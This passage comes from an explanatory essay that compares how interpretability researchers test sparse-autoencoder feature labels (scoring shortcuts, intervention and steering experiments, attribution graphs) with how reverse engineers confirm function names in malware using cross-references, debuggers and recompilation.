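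One rule counts the marked tokens in a passage and accepts the passage unless the count equals the number of marks that inactive passages get in that run. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

The cause is in the code that places the marks. Suppose every activating passage has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. The code marks only tokens that reach 30% of the passage's maximum, so each of these passages gets one mark. In each inactive passage, the code places as many marks as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so each inactive passage gets three marks. Someone could sort these passages perfectly by counting marks, without using the label or the text. In the stored runs, activating passages had an average of 1.9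 marks and inactive ones had 3.6.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because using the rule depends on knowing how many marks the inactive passages get. Chen also tried a second rule, which uses only the unlabeled passages in a run and rejects those with the most marks. It scored 0.905. Chen had devised this rule after examining the data, so a second test used the same rule, fixed in advance, on 500 new features. The rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a much smaller set of 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B, the original count rule scored 0.981 and the language models scored 0.794, but the result without the extra information was inconclusive.

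The position of the marks also reveals which passages are activating. Neuronpedia cuts most activating passages so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens, and 91% of them peak there. A rule that accepts a passage if its middle token is marked scored 0.979. This figure depends on Chen's reconstruction of the marks, which the stored runs don't include. The rule would score 0.880 if the marks on the inactive passages were placed randomly. A newer version of Delphi no longer centers the passages by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive passage. Another simple rule therefore scored 0.978 on passages that Chen built with a copy of Delphi's method.

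Simulation scores have similar weaknesses. On Neuronpedia's centered passages, predicting an activation of 1 on the middle token and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.732. OpenAI's released data uses top-and-random sampling and lists the five most activating texts first. Predicting 1 throughout those five texts and 0 throughout the rest gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the labels. GPT-4 couldn't see the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this method. A good label may also legitimately produce some of this correlation by helping to identify the right texts. But the result shows that a simulation score can be fairly high, by the standards of that data, even when the predictions don't distinguish active from inactive tokens within a text.

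### Controls, and whether the rankings hold up

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label, and if a label borrowed from another feature doesn't beat that rule. The best rule's score then becomes the baseline, in place of 0.5. Chen also recommends removing the clues where possible:

- Give inactive passages the same patterns of marks as activating ones.
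- Cut passages at random positions, so that the peak can fall anywhere.
- For simulation, report separately how well the predictions distinguish tokens within the same text.

Matching the marks reduced the count rule's score to 0.499 and the middle-token rule's to 0.494, both about chance. When Chen reran Llama 3.1 70B on the new passages, its score changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently not been using these clues, even though they would have raised its score. Gemini may have used the middle-token clue. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those passages may have been harder to judge. Chen couldn't run the same test on Gemini because Google has retired that version.

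Labels were also informative after Chen removed the position clue. On new passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev got an average correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 0.194 and 0.019. The middle-token prediction got 0.003. So a scorer can do much better with the right label than with the wrong one, but the size of the score on the original test sets wasn't enough to show this.

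Chen did not find that published rankings were wrong. For 49 features, Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the new passages and a correlation of 0.512 with the middle-token prediction scores. The simulation scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages, but a separate experiment indicated that the difference came from the passages' shorter length, not from centering. Chen also examined a published comparison in which a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher than one with 16,000. Removing the clues from the marks changed that gap by only 0.004.

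This is limited reassurance, because the ranking test involved only one scorer and one SAE. When Chen added a position clue to half the features, the test detected no harm in any of 200 attempts. The second comparison covered a single pair of dictionaries. The repeated-scoring experiment by van der Ben and colleagues couldn't have revealed the problem either, because a clue present in every run doesn't make scores vary between runs.

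### A record to check against

Researchers grade a predicted function name against a name that a programmer chose before the test existed, but they grade a feature label against the feature's activations, which the explainer also used to write the label. They usually hold out some texts for scoring so that the explainer can't just describe the test passages. But the held-out texts usually come from the same corpus as the texts the explainer saw, so a coincidence that holds throughout that corpus will help the label fit both.

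Label scores have two advantages over name scores. Researchers can compute a label score for any feature that activates, whereas a reverse engineer studying unknown malware has no original name to compare a guess with. Unusual wording also doesn't lower a label's score if it leads to the same predictions, but it can lower a name's score.

Faulty test sets can inflate both kinds of score. A naming model that does well because the test contains copies of its training functions still names those functions correctly, whereas Chen's count rule scored 0.969 without producing any information about what the features respond to.

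Labels can also fail to predict activations on new kinds of text. OpenAI's post *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which announced simulation scoring, warned that even high-scoring labels could do very poorly on text unlike the test data, because they only describe a correlation. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) address this for a medical search system by writing labels using one collection of medical texts and testing them on five others. They report that the labels still worked. Passing this kind of test makes a label more trustworthy, but the test still measures only how well the label predicts when the feature activates, so even the description of the "John" neuron that omitted John could have earned a perfect score.

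## How reverse engineers confirm a name

A reverse engineer studying unknown malware has no debug copy to check names against. They can still test a name by working out what else would have to be true if it were right, then checking whether it is. This can't recover the programmer's original wording, but it can show that a name describes the wrong role.

Suppose a stripped program contains these two functions:

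```c
void sub_401c20(unsigned char *a1, int a2)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < a2; i++)
        byte_406080[i] = sub_401b90(a1[i], i);
    byte_406080[a2] = 0;
}

void sub_401d00(void)
{
    sub_401c20(unk_405000, 96);
    char *v1 = strstr(byte_406080, "host=");
    if (v1)
        sub_4022d0(v1 + 5);
}
```

The library function `strstr` looks for one piece of text inside another. The 96 bytes at `unk_405000` look random, and `sub_401b90` is a long, convoluted series of arithmetic operations. The analyst guesses that `sub_401c20` decrypts the program's settings, including a server address, and tentatively names it `decrypt_config`. That name is right only if the function turns encrypted data into readable data and the program uses the result as its configuration.

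### Checking the surrounding code

The cheapest checks use cross-references and don't involve running anything:

| What to check | Fits `decrypt_config` | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Callers | One caller passes unreadable bytes and then searches the result for text | Forty callers pass different data, so `decrypt_string` would be better |
| Callees | `sub_401b90` combines each byte with a secret key | There is no key, so this is only an encoding, such as Base64 |
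| Strings and constants | The caller looks for "host=" | The code contains the starting constants of MD5, which computes a hash that nobody can decrypt |
| Data it writes | Code that opens network connections reads the buffer | Only code that displays a message reads the buffer |

The callers also show whether the function encrypts or decrypts. Many simple ciphers use the same operation for both, so the body of the function may fit both names equally well. If the caller passed readable text and sent the result over the network, `decrypt` would be the wrong name.

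A name can be wrong even when all the evidence in the middle column is present. For example, malware might decrypt a decoy configuration that it never really uses.

### Predicting what the function will do

A debugger runs a program and lets the analyst pause it, read its memory and change values. IDA's debugger also has a feature, Appcall, that calls a single function on chosen input. According to Hex-Rays' *Practical Appcall examples*, IDA saves the state of the paused program, puts the arguments in place, jumps to the start of the function and sets a breakpoint where the function will return. Hex-Rays' *Appcall* warns that this depends on a correct function prototype, meaning the types of the arguments and the return value. If the analyst swapped the two arguments of `sub_401c20`, the function would treat the length as an address and probably crash.

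Suppose the analyst thinks that `sub_401b90` XORs each byte with one of four key bytes in turn. (XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.) In the debugger, the key bytes turn out to be 5A 13 C7 08, written in base 16. Before calling the function, the analyst works out what it should produce, along with what it would produce if it added the key instead:

| Input | Output if XOR | Output if addition |
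|---|---|---|
| 00 00 00 00 | 5A 13 C7 08 | 5A 13 C7 08 |
| FF FF FF FF | A5 EC 38 F7 | 59 12 C6 07 |

Four zero bytes would be a poor test because both hypotheses predict the same output. A result of A5 EC 38 F7 from the second input would rule out addition. A longer input would also test whether the key repeats after four bytes.

This test supports only part of the name. Applying XOR twice with the same key restores the original data, so the output can't show whether the programmer meant the function to encrypt or decrypt. The output also doesn't show that the data is a configuration.

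To test that, the analyst can pause the program just after `sub_401c20` returns, replace the address after "host=" with their own machine's address, and let the program continue. If the buffer is the configuration, the program should try to contact the new address. If it contacts the old one, it must get the address from somewhere else, and `config` is wrong or at least incomplete.

When running the program is difficult or dangerous, the analyst can test a guess about a routine by reimplementing it. Hex-Rays' *Analyzing encrypted code* gives an example from a virus called Ripper, in which the bytes after a function call make no sense as instructions. This suggests that the function decrypts them, so the analyst writes a short script that performs the same decryption on those bytes. If the guess is right, the bytes should turn into sensible instructions, which a wrong key would be very unlikely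 to produce.

### How practitioners test their guesses

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 people with at least three years of reverse-engineering experience. They asked each person to reopen a program they had recently studied and repeat their steps while sharing their screen. Three people used practice programs instead because their real work was confidential. The sessions averaged 70 minutes.

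The participants worked in three phases. They began with an overview of the program, and 15 of them listed its strings and the system or library functions it calls. Then they scanned the parts that seemed important, looking for familiar patterns. Once they had a specific hypothesis, they usually tested it by experiment, which often led to new questions and more scanning.

All 16 participants drew conclusions from single clues, such as a call to a particular library function, and 12 also did so from particular sequences of clues. For example, one participant was studying a malware function that contained the addresses of well-known websites. The function tried to connect to each site and returned a nonzero value if it succeeded. The participant had seen this pattern before and concluded that the malware was checking for an internet connection.

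For the experiments, 13 people ran the program under chosen conditions and 12 used a debugger. Nine sometimes read the code line by line because it was short or because the program was hard to run, as with a cheap camera's firmware. Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

To compare the program with another implementation, eight participants rewrote part of the code themselves, and five looked for a public version of the algorithm. One participant thought some malware was using Blowfish, a published encryption algorithm. They downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's, and ran both on a file of zeros to check whether the malware's version had been modified. Zeros work better here than in the XOR example because Blowfish scrambles whole blocks of data, so almost any change to the algorithm would change the output. Both programs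 would have to use the same key, though.

People don't test every guess this carefully. Another participant, reading a function in a card game, noticed that it filled an array with the numbers 0 to 51. They took this to be a deck of cards, decided they knew enough about the function and went back to its caller. That was probably a sensible use of time, since a mistake would have been easy to notice later.

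The study shows which methods experienced people use, but not how well those methods work. The participants were repeating an analysis they had already done, so the sessions can't show how many of their original guesses were wrong.

### Names suggested by a language model

The first guess can also come from a language model. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About two-thirds found the models occasionally helpful, and a quarter found them highly advantageous.

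The researchers then recorded 48 of these people, 24 self-described novices and 24 experts, for a total of 109 hours. Each person studied two purpose-built programs of 26 functions and could use a language model on one of them, chosen at random. The model could suggest names, summarize functions and look for security flaws. Participants explained in writing how to get a secret out of each program, and the researchers graded their explanations from 0 to 8.

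Dividing this score by the time taken gives a rate of understanding. With a model, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts' rate didn't change significantly. They were faster on some standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but slower on two functions specific to the program.

Name accuracy followed a similar pattern. On 13 functions that implement well-known algorithms, 85% of the models' names were right, compared with 66% of people's. On the other 37 functions, the models got 57% right and people got 65%, which was not a significant difference. A suggested name like `base64_decode` was therefore fairly safe, but one like `decrypt_config` needed more checking.

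Experts with a model also ended up with more names, types and comments, an average of 84 compared with 54 for experts without one. For novices, the averages were 67 and 41. The number that people added by hand was correlated with how well they understood the program, but the number that the model added was not. Basque and colleagues conclude that more of the model's additions were unhelpful than helpful, and suggest that choosing a name helps because it makes the analyst commit to a hypothesis. Choosing names may help, but the correlation doesn't show that it does, because people who understand more of a program also have more to name. The lack of a correlation for the model's additions is also weak evidence about whether any particular addition was useful.

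The clearest harm came from invented security flaws. Three participants each described a nonexistent buffer overflow (a bug in which a program writes past the end of a buffer) that the model had suggested, and they spent more than three times the average time on those functions. Overall, though, ten of the 48 explanations written with a model contained at least one misunderstanding, the same number as among the 48 written without one.

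The participants weren't allowed to run the programs or use a debugger, so they couldn't test a suspected overflow by sending the program an input that was too long. In ordinary work, someone might have caught the mistake sooner. The accuracy figures are also out of date, because the models were GPT-4o and others of its generation. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may check their suggestions less often.

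### What recompilation can establish

An analyst can also test their reading of a function by writing source code for it, compiling that code and comparing the result with the original instructions. *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) calls an exact match "perfect decompilation" and describes a 24-hour contest to achieve it. A total of 188 people submitted code for 23 programs in five languages, and their teams produced 329 perfect solutions. The programs still had their function names, so the contest didn't test whether people could recover them.

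Burk and colleagues treat each submission as a hypothesis about how a function works. Source code is a more precise hypothesis than an English description such as "This function averages a list of integers," which doesn't specify what happens when the list is empty.

An exact match is also better evidence than passing a set of tests, because identical instructions behave the same way on every input if they call the same functions and use the same data. For one program in the contest, the two leading teams passed every test but never matched the instructions. One had used ordinary floating-point numbers where the original used complex numbers.

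*Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for a match. A language model proposes source code and compiler settings, the system compiles the code, and the remaining differences guide the next attempt. In one example, the proposed code extended a byte as a signed number, while the original extended it as an unsigned one. This difference showed that the proposed code used the wrong type, and changing the type fixed the mismatch.

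For `decrypt_config`, a match that included `sub_401b90` could confirm that the arithmetic is XOR for every byte and position, which the debugger test couldn't. But the match would be just as exact if the analyst renamed the function `water_plants` and the loop variable `banana`. The compiler uses a local variable's name to work out which variable the programmer means, and the name has no effect on the instructions. Bi and colleagues rely on this when they prepare training data. They replace the programmers' names for variables, functions and types with standard ones, then recompile the code to verify that the instructions haven't changed. (They ignore differences in addresses and symbol names.)

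There are a few exceptions. In C, for example, an `assert` statement can store the text of the condition it checks, including variable names, so the program can print it in an error message. An analyst can find that text by searching the program's strings, without recompiling anything.

A match doesn't identify the original source code either. Bi and colleagues tested Echo on Mirai, malware whose source is public, and exactly matched 35.5% of its 62 distinct functions. Echo couldn't try the settings used to build the malware, so its matches came from other combinations of source code and settings that produced the same instructions.

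In the contest, people mostly renamed variables late in their work on a function, once they had a better idea of what the variables were for. Some teams renamed variables in Go programs hoping the compiler would choose different registers, but Burk and colleagues don't report that this worked.

### How a wrong name spreads

Fourteen of the 16 people in the study by Votipka and colleagues renamed variables as they worked. One said a call to an address meant nothing to them, but after renaming the function, they could tell at a glance that the program was reading a file. Renaming a function in IDA changes its name everywhere the program calls it, so a wrong name will mislead people in all those places.

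Suppose the 96 bytes are a decoy, and the analyst named the function `decrypt_config` without testing it. A colleague who shares the analysis then names the buffer `config` and the calling function `load_config`. A third person checks `decrypt_config` by looking at its caller and takes `load_config` as confirmation. The three names agree only because they all depend on the first guess, as can happen with GenNm's predictions. To avoid this, the third person has to use evidence that was in the program before anyone renamed anything, such as the call to `strstr`, or repeat the test in the debugger. In the `postorder` experiment, too, the people who answered correctly had checked how the code used each argument.

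A shared database can spread a wrong name to other programs. Two of the participants used Lumina, a Hex-Rays server that supplies names for functions it recognizes. Like names from signature files that analysts make from their own work, these names may come with no record of how anyone confirmed them. None of these studies measured how often wrong names spread, but *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) interviewed experienced reverse engineers and found that they had difficulty managing hypotheses, organizing results and reporting findings.

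An analyst can mark doubt by keeping the placeholder, adding a prefix such as `maybe_`, or writing a comment. They can also choose a name that goes no further than the evidence. After the test with FF bytes, `xor_to_buffer` would be justified. Once the analyst knows that the caller passes unreadable bytes and gets text back, `decrypt_text` is reasonable. They could wait to use `decrypt_config` until they have changed the address and seen the program try to contact the new one. A comment such as "changed host in debugger, connection followed" would let the next person repeat the test.

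## How researchers confirm a feature label

An analyst could test the name `decrypt_config` by changing the server address in memory and checking where the program connected. Researchers can test a feature's label in a similar way. They stop the network at one layer, change the feature's activation and let the remaining layers run. They have to state beforehand how the model's behavior should change if the label is correct, because it is easy to explain any result as fitting the label afterward.

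### Changing one feature at a time

Most of these edits can take the form:

```
h′ = h + (a′ − a)d
```

Here h is the layer's activation vector, d is the feature's direction, a is the feature's normal activation and a′ is the new one. Setting a′ to zero removes the feature, and setting it above a amplifies the feature. The researcher can also set a′ to the feature's activation on another input to test whether the feature carries information that differs between the two inputs.

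Gu and colleagues also used this kind of edit to redraw images. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) that it keeps the SAE's reconstruction errors out of the result. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) instead accounts for those errors by running the SAE's unedited output through the model and measuring all changes from that baseline.

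Each kind of edit also needs a comparison:

| Edit | Comparison | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature | Remove an unrelated feature active on the same token, with an equally large change to h | Whether any change of that size has the same effect |
| Amplify the feature | Add a random direction of the same length | Whether the edit merely disrupts the model |
| Amplify the feature | Ask for the concept in a prompt | Whether the model can produce the concept at all |
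| Copy the value from another input | Copy it from an input where the concept is the same | Whether the copying itself causes the change |

Two edits of the same length can still differ in how strongly they affect the model. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that some features need much more amplification than others to produce the same effect. It also found that the amount needed partly depends on how many similar directions the dictionary contains and how close they are. Instead of matching edits by length, researchers can match them by how much they change the next-token probabilities, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did.

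### A prediction for one feature

Take Liu and Deng's Gemma-2-9B feature that promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Suppose someone labels it "words for freezing and keeping things cold", and it is active at the end of this prompt: "To keep the fish for a month, put it in the". The label predicts that removing the feature will make "freezer" less likely but hardly affect "oven", and that removing a comparison feature will do little to either. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

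| Edit | Logit of "freezer" | Logit of "oven" | Odds of "freezer" over "oven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Remove the cold feature | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Remove a comparison feature | 7.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 to 1 |

These results would support the label. If "oven" had also fallen by 3, the feature would seem to promote kitchen appliances in general, and the label would be wrong. If removing the comparison feature had lowered "freezer" just as much, the experiment would give no reason to prefer this label. If "freezer" hadn't changed, the experiment wouldn't have shown that the feature plays a role in this sentence.

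The researcher could then copy the feature's value into the model's run on the prompt "To keep the fish warm until dinner, put it in the", which should make "freezer" more likely. Amplifying the feature while the model writes a story about a holiday should produce more ice and snow than amplifying a random direction does, and should not just make the model repeat the word "freezer".

Liu and Deng applied the removal test to each feature's top tokens, and the features usually passed, but the weights already make this outcome likely. Subtracting a direction that matches a token's row in the unembedding matrix lowers that token's logit unless later layers counteract the change, and few layers remain near the end of the model. Predictions about whole sentences are more likely to fail, so they are better tests.

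### The first test of both claims

A label usually implies that the unit is active on a concept and only on that concept, and that it passes information about the concept on to the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, seems to be the first systematic test of both claims. It examines the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL.

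To test the first claim, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fit each label. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label. The labels' precision was 0.64. A neuron labeled "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Recall was 0.50, meaning only half of the examples that activated a neuron fit its label. F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Within this high-scoring group, simulation scores didn't help identify the better labels, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1.

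Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the misses may come from weak activations that the labels were never meant to cover. A label that omits these activations is still incomplete.

Researchers tested whether a set of neurons carries a particular piece of information by copying activations from one prompt into another. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons carries the year, copying their activations from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, those neurons don't carry the year in this task. Other tasks included converting miles to kilometers, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

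For each task, the researchers selected a share of the neurons in a layer, from 1% to all of them, and measured how often the swap produced the predicted answer. Neurons selected by their GPT-4 labels did about as well as randomly selected ones on most tasks. They did better than random only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than neurons selected because their activations tracked the concept. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

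This is strong evidence that the labels were a poor guide to which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence that any given label was wrong. A neuron could signal that a year is present without encoding which year. "Years" would be a reasonable label for it, but replacing the neuron's value for 2000 with its value for 2023 would change nothing. The neurons selected by activation also had an advantage because the researchers picked them using the test prompts.

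### Activating a feature with new texts

If a text fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, either the label is wrong or the feature responds to only part of the concept. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of wrong labels, both from Neuronpedia. The label for one feature was about instructions for web development, but texts written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. Texts written to fit a new label, which named the programming language Dart and some of its standard components, activated the feature strongly. The other feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

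Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When the prompt also included an automatically written label, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many labels were too general.

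The researchers applied this test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels predicted activations with a score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. So most of the failures came from the feature rather than the generated text.

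About 6% of well-labeled features is a small share, but Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly four-fifths of their original sample because some features were too rare and others stopped responding when the passages were shortened. The remaining features were probably simpler than average. They also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. Low sensitivity limits what a removal experiment can establish, because the experiment measures a feature's role only on texts where the feature is active. A feature labeled "harmful requests" might have a clear effect on the requests it detects while the model handles the rest by other means.

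### Steering compared with a simple prompt

Amplifying a feature tests whether its label describes something the feature can produce. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *AxBench* on 500 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia's labels for two Gemma models. For each concept, the researchers amplified the feature with the matching label while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero.

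The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect the concept in text, where an AUC of 0.5 is chance:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
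| SAE feature chosen using example texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The last two rows are the most informative about labels. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose the feature that best distinguished example texts, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore often contained a feature that detected the concept better than the one labeled with it. However, the texts weren't hard to sort, since a method that only counts words scored 0.914. Steering didn't improve, so a feature that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily work well for steering a model to produce it.

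The low steering scores alone don't refute the labels. The difference between average activations also steered poorly, even though it came directly from examples of the concept, so the crude method of adding one direction everywhere is probably part of the problem. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tended to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results on the same benchmark. They used the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", as labels, and matched each tag with the feature whose activity best predicted it. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA's published result but below prompting. Steering and prompting scored nearly the same on the rating for including the concept, which depends most directly on the label.

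Although they chose the features by what activated them, amplifying those features produced the same topics. They had also filtered for features with a measurable effect on the output, but dropping that filter made only a modest difference. However, these features were the best matches from each forum, so the result shows that some labels describe both a feature's inputs and its effects, but not how often ordinary labels do. An amplified feature may also do things it doesn't do at its usual strength, so Jørgensen and Hansen go too far in thinking that successful steering can confirm a label as the "ground truth".

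Label scores are also a weak guide to steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and compared how well their labels predicted activations with how well their features steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. When the researchers kept only the features that most affected the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved but the correlation disappeared. They compared averages for whole SAEs, so the study can't show whether a better label on a particular feature makes that feature's effect easier to predict.

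### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

A successful edit can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a small example that follows an argument by Makelov and colleagues. A layer has three values, and the output is the sum of the second and third:

```
input A:                     (2, 0, 1)    output 1
input B:                     (0, 0, 0)    output 0
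direction:                   (1, 1, 0)/√2
B with A's value along it:   (1, 1, 0)    output 1
```

Copying input A's value along this direction into the model's run on input B produces A's output. The direction therefore seems to carry the difference between the inputs, even though A's output normally comes entirely from the third value, which the edit doesn't change. The direction reads the first value, which doesn't affect the output, and writes to the second, which neither input normally uses. Copying the first and second values separately would show that the result is misleading, because neither copy changes B's output.

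Removing a feature can leave a model's output unchanged even when the model uses that feature. Suppose a later neuron is active whenever at least one of two features is active. If both are active, removing either one leaves the neuron active, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Sparse autoencoders make this mistake more likely by splitting one concept into several features. Removing those features together would reveal their role, but the researcher has to know which ones belong together.

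When an algorithm chooses many features to edit at once, a successful edit is poor evidence for the label of any one of them. In the RAVEL benchmark, for example, an algorithm learns which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE scored 0.72 and one whose directions had to stay near random starting points scored 0.73. An SAE with completely random directions still scored about 0.6. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, the algorithm can apparently find a combination that works in almost any dictionary.

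### Attribution graphs as cross-references

A reverse engineer checks a function's name against its callers and callees. The nearest equivalent for a feature is an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build these graphs by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input. The strength of the connection from feature s to a later feature t is:

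```
A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)
```

Here a is the activation of s, and w measures how strongly s drives t through the layers between them. If s has an activation of 4 and w is 0.5, s contributes 2 to t. The input to t is the sum of all the contributions to it, and t is active if that sum exceeds its threshold.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features for writing the first letter of each word, and these feed into a feature labeled "say DAG". To test the label of a first-letter feature, a researcher could check whether its input comes from the right word and whether it promotes the right output.

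Unlike a cross-reference, a connection in the graph doesn't correspond to an instruction in the original program. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. For each graph, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but the original model may still compute it in another way. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another. This may be why "National" has so little influence in the graph for "DAG".

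The labels in a graph can agree because they share the same mistake. Suppose an explainer reads passages full of acronyms and labels three connected features "acronyms", when all three respond to capital letters in brackets. The graph would look consistent, just as the name `load_config` seemed to support the name `decrypt_config`. Only the tokens at the two ends of the graph have known meanings, so a label is easier to check if its feature connects directly to one of them.

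Researchers can test their interpretation of a graph by intervening on the model's features. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and found that the effects on other features and the output mostly agreed with their graphs. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* lets users label a graph and then set its features to any value. These checks take extra work, and some studies haven't done them. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an automatic labeling system for graphs and reports how stable its results were across prompts, but does not yet include interventions. Even a successful intervention confirms only the connection between features, not their labels, because suppressing one feature would weaken the other whatever they were called.

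### How this differs from using a debugger

A debugger lets an analyst change one byte of memory, and interpretability tools let a researcher change one activation, while everything else starts out the same. The researcher has one advantage, since a script can repeat the edit on thousands of prompts, whereas malware may detect the debugger and behave differently.

An analyst can call `sub_401b90` on its own. The function takes a byte and a position and returns a byte, so the XOR hypothesis predicts one exact output for the bytes FF FF FF FF, and any other result refutes it. A feature instead adds a vector to the residual stream, and its effect depends on everything else there. If the label "words for freezing" is right, removing the feature should make "freezer" less likely, but the label doesn't predict by how much. The researcher has to decide in advance how large a drop would count, then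 compare the measured drop with the drops from other edits. One failed prompt might be an exception, so refuting the label usually requires a pattern of failures.

The feature's effect also spreads along many paths, since every later layer reads the residual stream. Other features may supply the same information, and later layers may offset part of the change. Programs can have backups too, such as a second server address that malware may connect to when an analyst blocks the first. But that address and the instructions that use it are in the program, and the analyst can find them by following cross-references. A researcher who removes a feature and sees no effect has no comparable list of alternatives to check.
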